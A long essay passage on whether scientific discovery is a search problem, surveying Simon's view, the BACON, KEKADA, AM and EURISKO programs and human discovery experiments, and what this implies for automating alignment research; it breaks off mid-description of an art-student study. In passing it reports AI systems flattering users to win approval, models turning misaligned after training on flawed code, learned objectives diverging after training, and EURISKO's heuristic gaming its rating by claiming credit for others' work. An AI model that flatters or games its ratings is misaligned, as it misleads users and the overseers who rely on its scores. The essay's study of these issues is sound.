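# Is scientific discovery a search problem, and what that means for automating alignment research

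## What does it mean to call scientific discovery a search?

Scientific discovery can mean either the process of finding out something new about the world or what is found, such as a planet, a cure, a law or a theory. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the process has a method. Some have held that it follows rules that a person could learn and a machine could carry out. Others have held that the decisive step is a flash of insight, which nobody can teach. From the 1950s on, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, and Allen Newell, a computer scientist, argued that there is a method. In their view, scientists discover things much as chess players find good moves. They search selectively through a large set of possibilities, using rules of thumb to decide where to look and recognising familiar patterns along the way.

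If this position, the search view, is right, a computer that searches well enough and knows enough can make discoveries. If it leaves out something essential, computers may do a lot of searching while people still have to decide what to search for. Which is true matters in every science, and it has become urgent in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended and checking whether they do, because some researchers hope to hand much of that work to AI systems.

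Some of the old disagreement is about what "discovery" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that the word can refer to the moment of insight or to the whole of a successful inquiry. A method for conducting an inquiry need not be a method for having an insight. The rest of the disagreement is substantive, and an example of a search makes it easier to follow.

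### The parts of a search

Suppose someone has forgotten the code to a lock with six dials, each marked 0 to 9. She sets the dials from left to right. The digits she has chosen so far are the *state* of her search, and in the starting state she has chosen none. An *operator* is a step from one state to another. Here there are ten, one for each digit she might put on the next dial. The *problem space* is the set of all the states she can reach from the start by applying operators. She also needs a *goal test*, a way to tell whether a candidate solves the problem. Here, she pulls on the shackle to see whether the lock opens.

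Ten options at each of six steps give a million paths. At five seconds each, she would need about 58 days without sleep to try them all.

But the lock is old, and if she pulls gently on the shackle while she turns a dial, the dial catches slightly at some digits. She keeps only the two digits per dial where it catches most, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 paths, or 64, and she can try them all in under six minutes. This is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing which step to try next that doesn't guarantee success. If the correct digit is among the two she keeps nine times out of ten, and the dials are independent of one another, then all six correct digits are among those she keeps only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Otherwise, all 64 attempts fail. She can then widen the search to three digits per dial, which makes 729 paths and takes about an hour.

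She can also shrink the problem by changing its *representation*, meaning the variables, categories and notation in which she states it. If she remembers that the code was somebody's date of birth, she can look for a day, a month and a year instead of six digits. A whole century holds only about 36,500 candidates, even before she uses a heuristic. Her new representation adds a fact, but a change of representation can help without adding one. Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, insisted that two representations can contain exactly the same information and still differ greatly in how much work it takes to draw a given conclusion from them. For example, Roman and Arabic numerals can record the same numbers, but long division is much harder in Roman numerals.

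The lock's maker fixed the dials, the digits and the test before she began searching. A scientist seldom starts with both the possible answers and the test for them already fixed, and most of the argument over the search view is about what follows from this.

### Why Reichenbach and Popper saw no logic of discovery

Early modern writers on science were more hopeful about method than their successors. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), Bacon, Descartes and Newton all claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths, and they thought the main reason to believe a claim was that the right method had produced it. By the nineteenth century, writers were beginning to separate how a claim is generated from how it is justified. William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, held in 1840 that every discovery starts from a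 "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace. He thought rules could help a scientist develop and test the thought, but not come up with it.

Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) gave the separation its standard names. He illustrated it with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it to the public. Finding the theorem belongs to the *context of discovery*, while presenting and defending it belongs to the *context of justification*. In a later book, which William Bechtel and Robert Richardson quote at length in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* (1993), Reichenbach wrote that there are no logical rules for building a "discovery machine" that could take over the creative work of the genius, and that a logician can only examine how a theory relates to the facts once someone has proposed it.

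Karl Popper separated the origin of an idea from its logical analysis even more sharply. He wrote that how a new idea comes to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question for empirical psychology. Logical analysis concerns whether anyone can test a statement and whether it contradicts other statements that we accept.

There are two separate claims here. The first is that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether the idea is true. August Kekulé said that a dream prompted his idea that the benzene molecule is a ring, but other chemists had reason to accept the ring because of how benzene's compounds behaved, not because of the dream. This claim is hard to fault, and Simon had no need to dispute it. The second claim is that the process of conceiving ideas has no structure that logic could analyse. This doesn't follow from the first, because some ways of getting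 ideas can work much better than others even if an idea's origin is no evidence that it is true.

Despite his remark about the machine, Reichenbach thought that discoverers often reason by induction (generalising from cases), though he considered this a fact of psychology (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Mario Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004) even lists him among those who believed in a method of discovery, and puts Popper and Einstein on the opposite side.

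Alai also explains why the question persisted. We honour Newton and Lavoisier as exceptionally rational rather than lucky, so it seems that they must have had good reasons for the steps they took, which suggests that they followed rules. But if there are such rules, it is hard to see why people can't learn them and become Newtons, or follow them to a cure for cancer. Alai argues that a computer that made discoveries would settle the question in one direction. Computers work by following procedures, so it would prove that at least one logic of discovery exists. The argument then depends on what counts as making a discovery.

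### Simon's answer

No procedure for finding laws or theories can guarantee that its results are true, and Simon never claimed to have one that could. But some procedures are still better than others. For the woman with the lock, feeling for the catch is a better method than starting at 000000, even on a day when the catch misleads her. A logic of discovery, in this sense, is a set of standards for comparing search procedures by how efficiently they find solutions. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon wrote that "science is a gambling game" and called the logic of discovery a probabilistic theory of how scientists can improve their chances.

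Simon has arguably changed the subject. Reichenbach denied that rules could replace the genius, while Simon offers rules that raise the odds of discovery, and by "logic" he means little more than a reasoned procedure. But Popper had said that conceiving a theory is not open to logical analysis at all, and he was wrong if one can write down the steps of a procedure for doing so, run them and compare their results with those of other steps.

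Simon argued in a 1987 paper that the scientist is literally a problem solver. If so, science needs no separate theory of discovery, because scientists use the same processes as a physician making a diagnosis, an architect designing a house or a student solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In Simon's account, science differs in the number of spaces searched. Scientists search among theories, possible experiments, problems, representations and instruments, and a discovery in one space may have to wait for a discovery in another. Some of the greatest discoveries had to wait for the invention of differential equations or the thermometer.

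The account relies on recognition as well as search. An expert who looks at a chess position or an X-ray often sees at once what matters, because something in it matches a pattern in memory. Simon held that "insight" is only a name for this recognition, and that "judgment", "creativity" and "genius" can either be dropped or explained the same way. Surprise also depends on knowledge, because it requires expectations, and someone who knows little has few of them. Alexander Fleming was surprised to see bacteria dissolving near a mould in one of his dishes because he knew what a dish of bacteria normally looks like. Simon observed that after a surprise, good scientists tend to follow a heuristic of first finding out how far the phenomenon extends and then looking for its mechanism.

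People rely more on recognition and less on search when they know a subject well. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes experts as people who mostly recognise and calculate, using powerful methods specific to their subject. Novices have to use general methods. They can generate candidates and test each one, modify the candidates that came closest, or use means-ends analysis, in which they compare the present state with the goal, pick out a difference and look for an operator that reduces it. The paper concludes, surprisingly, that routine science resembles expert problem solving, while revolutionary science resembles novice problem solving. This is because nobody is yet an expert in an unexplored area, so everyone has to use general methods.

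Simon tried the account on his own career. In a long book, about half of the different words occur once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. He looked for a formula and found that 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) gives the share of words that occur *i* times. The shares from *i* upwards add up to 1/*i*, which fits another known regularity, that the *n*th most common word occurs about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. Next he looked for a mechanism that would produce these shares. The fractions made him think of ratios of factorials, which reminded him of something he had once seen in a table of integrals, so he searched the table and found the function he needed. Such functions turn up in probability problems, which suggested a random process. He then pictured a cascade of pools, with words used once in one pool, words used twice in the next one down, and each pool filling from above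 as fast as it drains below. The levels stay constant if a word's chance of being written next is proportional to the number of times the author has already used it.

Much of this looks like a chain of small searches, each set off by recognising something. Others, including the statistician Udny Yule as early as 1924, had reached closely related models, as one would expect if the steps came naturally to someone with the right training. But Simon's account is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was recalling events more than thirty years old in support of his own theory. He also admitted that he could not say where he got the cascade, which let him set up the equations.

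In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), Stephen Downes raises a different objection, that Simon places discovery in a single mind. When Hans Krebs worked out how the body makes urea, his assistant Henseleit did all the experimental work for much of the time while Krebs worked on theory, and neither man's thoughts alone make up the discovery. Downes allows that one could model two problem solvers who pool their results. Since a team can search too, his objection counts more against Simon's psychology of the individual scientist than against the search view.

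The harder difficulty, which Simon raised himself, is that some scientific problems have no clear goal. In the puzzle of the missionaries and the cannibals, who must all cross a river in a small boat without anyone being eaten, the solver knows exactly what a solution would be. Simon called a problem *well structured* when its starting point, permitted steps and goal test are all clear. Some scientific problems are like this. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier, for example, were looking for a body that would explain irregularities in the orbits of known planets, and they found Neptune. But Darwin, Simon and colleagues concede, was looking for nothing more definite than a way to put order into a confusing mass of facts about species and fossils. Such a problem is *ill structured*, which Bechtel and Richardson describe as having neither clear criteria for a correct solution nor a clear means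 of reaching one.

Simon responded that people solve large, vague problems by breaking them into small, definite ones, and that the small ones are no different from ordinary puzzles. That may well be true of the small problems, but it doesn't explain how someone finds the right way to break up the large one, or whether finding it is also a search.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

"Discovery is search" can mean two very different things, and people on both sides slide between them.

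The *weak thesis* is that one can describe any discovery afterwards as a path through some problem space. This is true but nearly empty. One can take a full record of what a scientist thought and did, call each moment a state, call whatever led from one moment to the next an operator, and call the last moment the goal. This method always produces a problem space with a path through it, because anything can count as an operator, including Kekulé's dream or a divine revelation. By the same method, a boulder rolling down a hill is searching for the valley floor. A description that fits whatever happens gives no reason to expect one outcome over another, and it gives a programmer nothing to run. The weak thesis suggests little more than that a discovery has intermediate steps worth looking for. That still has some value, since Whewell denied that the happy thought has such steps.

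The *strong thesis* is that someone can state the space, the heuristics and the goal test beforehand, and that these are enough to make the discovery. It can be tested by writing the three down, running the search and checking the result. The thesis holds for the lock, but it is hard to say what anyone could have written down for Darwin aboard the *Beagle*.

Simon wanted to establish more than the weak thesis, and he knew that anecdotes would not be enough. His main evidence was a set of computer programs, among them BACON, which recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from figures for the planets' distances and periods. He held that the programs started from essentially the same conditions as the human discoverers, so their processes were sufficient to make the discovery. The argument has the right form, but its strength depends on how much of the search space the programmers, who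 already knew the answer, had defined in advance.

Simon argued that a theory of discovery can safely make predictions only about scientists who worked before it existed. Later scientists may have read the theory and started to imitate it, so their behaviour would confirm it for a bad reason. The worry is fair, but someone reconstructing an old discovery can always choose a search space that contains the answer. A machine working on an open problem avoids both troubles, because nobody knows the answer when the run begins and we can inspect what people supplied.

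Such a test rarely gives a plain yes or no, because people may do part of the work. They may supply the goal test and leave the heuristics to the machine, or supply a question and leave the machine to find the representation. The less people contribute, the more support the strong thesis gains. Simon expected that their contribution could shrink a long way, since he counted problems and representations among the things scientists search for. His critics mainly object that no search can pick the right problem or produce a new concept. If they are right, people's contribution can't shrink as far as Simon expected.

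### What alignment research is, and how people check it

Developers train an AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it may behave differently from how they wanted, in ways that are hard to see. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' approval can learn to flatter them and get excellent approval ratings as a result. Alignment research therefore involves both getting AI systems to act as intended and finding out whether they do.

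Alignment research includes very different kinds of work, and for the question of automation it is most useful to sort them by how people tell good results from bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three cases in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

Some projects aim to raise or lower a number. For example, a team might count how often a model tells users what they want to hear, change the training, and count again. The team can check the result quickly and has little to argue about except whether the number is a good *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the property they care about. A model can do well on this test and still tell users what they want to hear in ways the test doesn't cover.

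A second group of projects resembles ordinary science, in which people judge a result by experiment or by proof. One of Carlsmith's examples is the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, became misaligned after training on computer code with security flaws. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, vary the code and see which explanation predicts the next result, although no single score settles what the finding means. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this group, because people have a good record of telling whether a proof is correct, even without software to check it.

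People can assess the remaining work only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith calls such work conceptual research. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues analysed the risk that training might produce a system with its own objective, which matches the trainers' objective during training but differs from it later. Neither they nor their readers had such a system to examine, so readers could only assess the argument.

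The label "conceptual research" depends on how the work can be checked, not on how deep its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Work can also change category, as some research on AI deception has. As AI systems have grown more capable, researchers have been able to run experiments on forms of deception that earlier authors could only reason about. The category depends on whether a test is available when someone has to decide whether to rely on the result.

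Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work but more worried about conceptual work, because philosophers and forecasters disagree for longer and settle fewer questions than biologists do. He still considers the matter open, since philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, and he finds current AI models decent at philosophy.

In the search view, the three kinds of work differ in their goal test. A program can count flattering answers for thousands of candidate training methods overnight, unattended. An experiment takes longer, and someone then has to interpret it. An argument has to be judged by a reader, so a machine that generates more arguments also creates more work for its readers.

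## What did the first discovery programs find, and what were they given?

BACON, the program behind Simon's boldest claims, is simple enough to run by hand, so it is easy to see what it was given and what it found. Pat Langley wrote the first version in the late 1970s and later built several more with Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. The user gives the program a table of measurements, and it searches for a formula that fits them.

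### Kepler's third law, step by step

Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, published in 1619, says that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the sun and P is its period, the time it takes to complete an orbit. The period therefore grows faster than the distance. Saturn, for example, is about nine and a half times as far from the sun as the Earth is, but takes more than 29 years to complete an orbit.

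BACON finds laws using only three rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, call INCREASING, DECREASING and CONSTANT. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio (INCREASING). If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product (DECREASING). If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row of the table, it proposes as a law that the quantity always has that value (CONSTANT). The program adds each new ratio or product to the table as another column and treats it just like the original measurements, so it can build up complicated formulas by applying the same rules repeatedly.

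The table below shows the rules applied to the six planets Kepler knew. The distances come from Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose observations Kepler used, as Albrecht Heeffer lists them in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values. Distances and periods are both scaled so that Earth's value is 1.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
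| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.089 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so INCREASING applies and the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so DECREASING applies and the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so DECREASING applies again and the program multiplies them to get D³/P². D³/P² barely varies, so CONSTANT applies and the program proposes Kepler's law.

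The rules allow other paths. D²/P also rises with P, so INCREASING would let the program divide D²/P by P and get D²/P², which isn't constant. BACON therefore has to search and can take wrong turns, but the search is very small. If the powers go no higher than three, there are only seven different laws in which some power of D divided by some power of P is constant, and a person with a calculator could try them all in a morning.

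### What the programmers supplied

The search is so small because the programmers had already narrowed it, mainly by choosing the two columns of data. An astronomer can also record a planet's brightness, its colour, the tilt of its orbit, how far the orbit departs from a circle and where the planet was on a given date, but BACON received only one number for each planet's distance and one for its motion. The programmers also had it look for a combination of the columns that stays constant, and they decided how much variation still counted as constant.

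The programmers also supplied tidy data. Heeffer points out that BACON.1, the first version, worked on three invented planets, at distances 1, 4 and 9 and with periods 1, 8 and 27, which its programmers said they had contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly. Three points are too few to single out a law. Heeffer shows that the formula P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10 fits them just as well, and he suspects that BACON.1 missed it because its rules were set up to find Kepler's law. He is right about the invented planets, but the real ones make a better case for BACON, because his formula gives Mercury a period slightly below zero.

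A later version, BACON.3, used real distances. It received the angle each planet moves through in a day instead of the planet's period. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no such table, but this seems minor, since dividing 360 degrees by the daily angle gives the period in days.

His complaint about the law of refraction is more serious. When light passes from air into water it bends, and the sine of the angle at which it arrives is always the same multiple of the sine of the angle at which it continues. BACON.4 found this law from a table that already contained the sines, so it only had to divide one column by the other. People had measured the angles since antiquity but didn't discover until the seventeenth century that they should be looking at sines.

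The old measurements would also have misled the program. In the second century Ptolemy tabulated the angles for light passing from air into water. As the angle in air goes from 10 to 80 degrees in steps of ten, the angle in water runs 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5, 50. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. Real measurements are never that regular, so somebody had evidently adjusted them to fit a pattern. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (Langley, Bradshaw and Simon, 1982) describes a rule in BACON.5 that computes how fast one column changes with another, then how fast that rate changes, and so on until the result is constant. On Ptolemy's table the rule would have found a constant at the second step and produced a simple, exact and wrong law, so somebody has to decide which data to trust before a program like this can start.

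BACON.6 could handle noisy measurements, but it needed more help from the user, who had to tell it which forms of law to consider, such as y = ax² + bx + c. The program then adjusted a, b and c until the fit stopped improving (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984, *The Search for Regularity*).

Scholars disagree about whether Kepler himself worked like BACON. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) calls his third law a product of pure induction from data, since he had no theory from which he could have derived it. Heeffer disagrees, because Kepler believed that God had built the universe on geometrical and musical proportions and spent years checking such proportions against the observations, which is roughly the reverse of what BACON does. Kepler reported that he thought of the law on 8 March 1618, miscalculated and rejected it, and came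 back to it on 15 May. He didn't record where the idea came from, so neither side can prove its case.

The strong thesis doesn't much depend on whether BACON retraces Kepler's steps. Langley and colleagues (1984) say they want methods sufficient to make a discovery and don't aim to explain the historical details. But Kepler's delay casts doubt on sufficiency too. He had worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years, and he could multiply and divide. If the data and BACON's three rules were enough, he should have found the law much sooner. Presumably he lacked, for most of that time, the idea that a simple law of this kind connected these two quantities, and the programmers had put that idea into BACON before the run began.

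### A law BACON was not built to find

Bradshaw and colleagues mention that they debugged the early versions of the program mainly on Kepler's law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction. The program succeeded on those three partly because they worked on it until it did, which is another reason Kepler's law is a weak test. Joseph Black's law of heat is a fairer test because they did not have it in mind when they designed the program.

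Around 1760 Black, a Scottish chemist, worked out what determines the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. Equal amounts of hot and cold water end up halfway between their starting temperatures. Equal volumes of water and mercury end up closer to the water's starting temperature, even though mercury is far heavier. Chemists had had such measurements for at least twenty-five years but couldn't make sense of them. Black explained them with a property of each substance, its *specific heat*, which determines how much a given amount of the substance counts in the average of the starting temperatures.

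BACON changes one thing at a time. With water in both containers, it finds that the final temperature is the average of the two starting temperatures, weighted by mass. When it replaces the water in the second container with mercury or alcohol, the weights in the average change. The name of a liquid can't go into a formula, so the program assigns each liquid a number based on the changed weights. If water gets 1, alcohol gets 0.456 and mercury 0.0332. At first this is circular, because the numbers only restate the results they came from. But when the program then changes the liquid in the first container, the same numbers work there too, which was not guaranteed. The numbers can now be treated as a useful property of the liquids.

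Of all BACON's results, specific heat looks most like a new idea. Alai objects that BACON identifies the property only by its effect and has no theory of what it is. He compares this to explaining that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. That's true, but Black couldn't say why mercury had a low specific heat either, and nobody denies that he made a discovery.

The same paper by Bradshaw, Langley and Simon gives the best argument against reading too much into the program's result. They sketch a version that starts with two ideas: that the total quantity of heat stays the same when liquids mix, and that temperature is the quantity of heat divided by the capacity to hold it. The form of the law then follows at once, and the program needs data only to fill in the specific heats. "Inductive search is essentially eliminated", they write, and they add that it becomes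 hard to see why brilliant eighteenth-century scientists had such trouble. Black's explanation was that his predecessors had confused the quantity of heat in a body with its intensity. Once someone had separated the two, little search was needed to find the law.

### KEKADA and the use of surprise

BACON's user lists the values of each variable, and the program runs through every combination without choosing what to measure next. A working scientist would stop to investigate a strange result.

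Deepak Kulkarni and Simon wrote KEKADA. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* describes it as a system that can carry out a complex series of experiments on problems from the history of science. The main problem it worked on was how the liver makes urea, which Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit had solved in the early 1930s. They kept thin slices of liver alive in a solution, added various substances and measured how much urea the slices produced.

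Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expected range for the outcome. If the result falls outside it, the program counts this as a surprise and tries to explain it next. For Krebs and Henseleit, the surprise came when they added ornithine, an amino acid, along with ammonia, and urea production rose sharply. KEKADA then proposes experiments to test whether similar substances have the same effect, whether it depends on the ammonia, and how it changes with the amount of ornithine. A little ornithine produces many times its own quantity of urea, so the urea can't all be made out of the ornithine. The ornithine must act as a catalyst that the liver uses and then regenerates, which leads to the cycle of reactions Krebs proposed.

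KEKADA does something that BACON can't, and many of its rules would work equally well in other laboratories. But its programmers gave it the question about urea, the liver-slice method, a stock of chemical knowledge and the expectations that made a surprise possible. It had no laboratory, so its results had to come from the historical experiments. Kulkarni and Simon had also derived its rules from a historian's detailed reconstruction of Krebs's work, so it is less surprising that the program reached the same conclusion as Krebs.

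Downes questions whether they describe even that. Simon compared laboratory notebooks to the reports that people in psychology experiments give of their thoughts just after a task. But scientists don't keep notebooks mainly to record their thoughts. The physicist Robert Millikan filled his with columns of figures and comments such as "beautiful, publish this". And Henseleit wrote many of the notes that are supposed to show what Krebs was thinking.

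Like his objection about teamwork, this one counts mainly against Simon's psychology. Downes more or less accepts this, and suggests treating Simon's rules as advice on building discovery machines, a subject the philosopher Clark Glymour had named "android epistemology". Downes's point about levels of explanation matters more for the strong thesis. Solving a problem in biology sometimes means moving to a different level, for example from cells to chemistry, and he finds nothing in Simon's account about when to move. This did not come up for KEKADA, because its programmers started it where Krebs had started.

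### AM and EURISKO, which had no target

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, had no particular problem to solve. Langley and colleagues (1982) report that it started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics. It made new concepts by narrowing, widening or combining old ones. It kept a list of possible tasks, ranked by how interesting they were according to its heuristics, and a task scored higher if several heuristics had proposed it. This process led AM to the natural numbers, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers, and to the conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

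AM seems to have done what critics of the search view say is impossible. Nobody had told it to look for primes, and it used a measure of interest instead of a goal test. For some years, many people in the field considered it the most impressive discovery program.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, a close reading of Lenat's thesis. They argued that his description of the program did not match the program itself. Some steps that he presented as the work of general heuristics seemed to depend on rules written for those particular steps, including the one that produced the idea of number. The paper showed that a reader could not tell how much the general heuristics had contributed to AM's results, though it did not show that the results were fake.

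Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and it often made new concepts by changing the code slightly. For example, AM started with a definition of equality in which two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. When AM deleted the part about first items, the remaining code checked only whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the concept of number.

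Random deletions worked in Lisp, though they usually turn an English sentence into nonsense, because Lisp is built out of functions and lists and is so close to mathematics that a short Lisp program has a good chance of meaning something mathematical. AM therefore owed part of its success to the language Lenat had written its concepts in. This also explains why it eventually stopped finding much. As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, the definitions grew longer, and small changes to them produced something worthwhile less often. Its heuristics, which Lenat had written with sets in mind, were also less useful once it was working with numbers.

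EURISKO was Lenat's attempt to fix this. It could modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. In 1981 and 1982 it won the national tournament of a science-fiction war game with strange fleet designs that experienced players hadn't thought of. But Lenat weeded out its bad results between runs, and he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first win. He also found that small changes to a heuristic rarely made sense until he had redesigned the notation for heuristics by hand. EURISKO used ratings as a proxy for usefulness, and one useless heuristic gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other, valuable heuristics.

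### The same problems given to people

If programmers make a discovery easy by supplying the right table, people given the same table should find it easy too. Qin and Simon (1990) tested this in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*. They gave 14 subjects the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers were, and asked them to find the relation while thinking aloud. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched among possible functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

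Both sides can use this result. Nine of the 14 didn't come close to the law, so finding the formula takes some skill even when somebody else has prepared the table. But four people found in a laboratory what Kepler had failed to find for years, and it's unlikely that all four were better at it than Kepler. They had the two columns and knew there was something to find.

David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar set a problem in which people had to produce their own data (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988, *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*). Twenty undergraduates learned to program a toy tank called BigTrak by pressing keys. "Forward 5" moved it five feet, and "fire 2" fired its gun twice. The experimenter then pointed to a key marked RPT, for "repeat", which also took a number, and asked them to find out how it worked. They had 45 minutes, and nobody told them whether they were right.

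In the program "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, repeat 2", the 2 sets how far back to go. The tank repeats the last two instructions once, so it fires and turns again. Seventeen of the 20 people first assumed that it would repeat something twice, because the number after the other keys sets how much or how many times. Nobody started with the right rule, but 19 worked it out, in about 20 minutes and 18 programs on average.

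Klahr and Dunbar describe this as a search in two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Some experiments reveal very little. For example, "repeat 1" after a one-instruction program produces the same behaviour under almost every hypothesis people proposed. The informative programs have at least three instructions and a repeat number greater than 1 but smaller than the number of instructions, because only the correct rule predicts what the tank will do in that case.

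Thirteen of the subjects, the "Experimenters", ran out of ideas and kept trying things without a stated hypothesis until they ran one of the informative programs and saw the rule in the result. The other seven, the "Theorists", concluded from their failures that the number could not be a count, and thought of the right rule without needing that experiment. To check that people could think of the rule this way, Klahr and Dunbar asked ten new subjects to list ways the key might work before they tried it. Five listed the correct rule, and the other five found it only after running an informative program.

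So people do sometimes work from the data, as BACON does, and succeed. They also change their representation, since "the number is a count" and "the number sets how far back to go" are different ways of stating the problem. But the change is small, and somebody had designed the toy to have a short answer. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) later added a space of ways to represent data and a space of types of experiment, though it is easier to list a space than to explain how anyone searches it.

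Dunbar and Klahr also gave the original task to 22 schoolchildren. Two found the rule, but 14 were certain they had. The children tended not to check a new hypothesis against results they had already seen, and a search with a bad goal test like this will stop at a wrong answer.

### Did the representation do the work?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made the most forceful case against BACON in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that Kepler had to work through a great mass of observations and beliefs about the heavens before he could ask how distance relates to period. He would hardly have needed years if he had been given a list of distances and periods and told to find an equation. In their view, the programmers did the difficult part, with hindsight, when they drew up the table. They also didn't think a better program could just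 prepare the table first, because what counts as relevant depends on the reasoning and changes as it proceeds.

Much of the evidence supports them, and a good part of it comes from the people who built the programs. Lenat and Brown attribute AM's success to its notation. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon found that, with the right concepts, finding Black's law took almost no search.

The BACON group's main defence is that they never claimed to have modelled all of science. Their 1983 paper says that discovery also includes gathering data and inventing instruments, and that BACON covers only the path from data to laws. Heeffer quotes a guess from their 1987 book that this path might take up between 1 and 10 per cent of a scientist's time. This answers the charge of overclaiming, but it also limits how far BACON can support Simon's view, which covers the rest of the work too.

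A better reply is that scientists also work from tables that other people made. In 1884 Johann Balmer, who taught geometry at a Swiss school, went to a lecture and heard the wavelengths of the four known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. He worked out a formula from those four numbers, and it correctly predicted further lines. Nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr did so some thirty years later. Balmer had chosen neither the variable nor the data, and he had no theory. If he made a discovery, then a program can also make one when somebody else has prepared its table.

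But Balmer's formula was new when he found it. Alai cites the philosopher Donald Gillies, who objected that Simon's programs only found laws people already knew, and that this isn't discovery. The objection is fair, because programmers can easily build in an answer they already know. Other early programs did find new things. META-DENDRAL, for example, discovered new rules for how three related families of organic molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer (Langley et al., 1982). Nobody knew in advance which rules it would find, but its programmers had given it known compounds, their measured spectra and a good deal of chemistry, including the two kinds of event its rules could mention, a bond breaking or an atom moving.

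META-DENDRAL is therefore better evidence for the strong thesis than BACON, even though its discoveries are much less famous. People specified the space, the heuristics and the goal test beforehand, and the search then produced knowledge they didn't have. BACON's work on specific heat gives the thesis weaker support, since its rules found a law they hadn't been designed to find. Its Kepler run barely supports the thesis. In each case, the thesis holds only for the work done after people had decided what to measure and what a result would look like. BACON, for example, did not have to work out from Brahe's observations and Kepler's library that distance and period were the variables to compare.

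## Can a search find the right problem to solve?

Critics of the search view think that the real discovery is often choosing what to compare, as BACON's programmers did. A search needs a goal test, which comes from a question that someone has to ask first. If asking that question is the hard part, even an excellent search program automates only the easier part of discovery.

Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution," since the solution may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Their example was Galileo, who asked how fast light travels. Many earlier thinkers had assumed that light takes no time to travel, so they had no speed to measure. Galileo proposed that two people stand far apart at night with covered lanterns, and that the second uncover his as soon as he sees light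 from the first. Light is much too fast for this, so he got no answer, but once people were asking the question, they could look for better methods. In the 1670s Ole Rømer showed from the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that light does take time to travel.

This objection holds even if we can explain where questions come from. Scientists can check an answer against its question, but they have nothing similar to check a question against. Galileo could not have proved to a sceptic that the speed of light was more worth studying than the colour of Mars.

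### Problem finding among art students

The psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels tried to measure how much formulating a problem matters, in a 1971 paper reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). They distinguished *presented* problems, where the problem, the method and the standard for a good solution are all known, from *discovered* problems, where someone first has to work out what the problem is, and drawing a still life can be either kind.

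They watched 31 advanced students at an art school, all men, work in a studio one at a time. One table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, an antique book and a floppy velvet hat. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew them until he felt he had finished. Nobody told him what the drawing should be about.

Before each student started to draw, an observer noted how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored them. Some students just carried objects from one table to another, while others looked through a prism or folded a hat into new shapes. Five well-known artists and critics, who didn't know who had drawn what, then rated the drawings.

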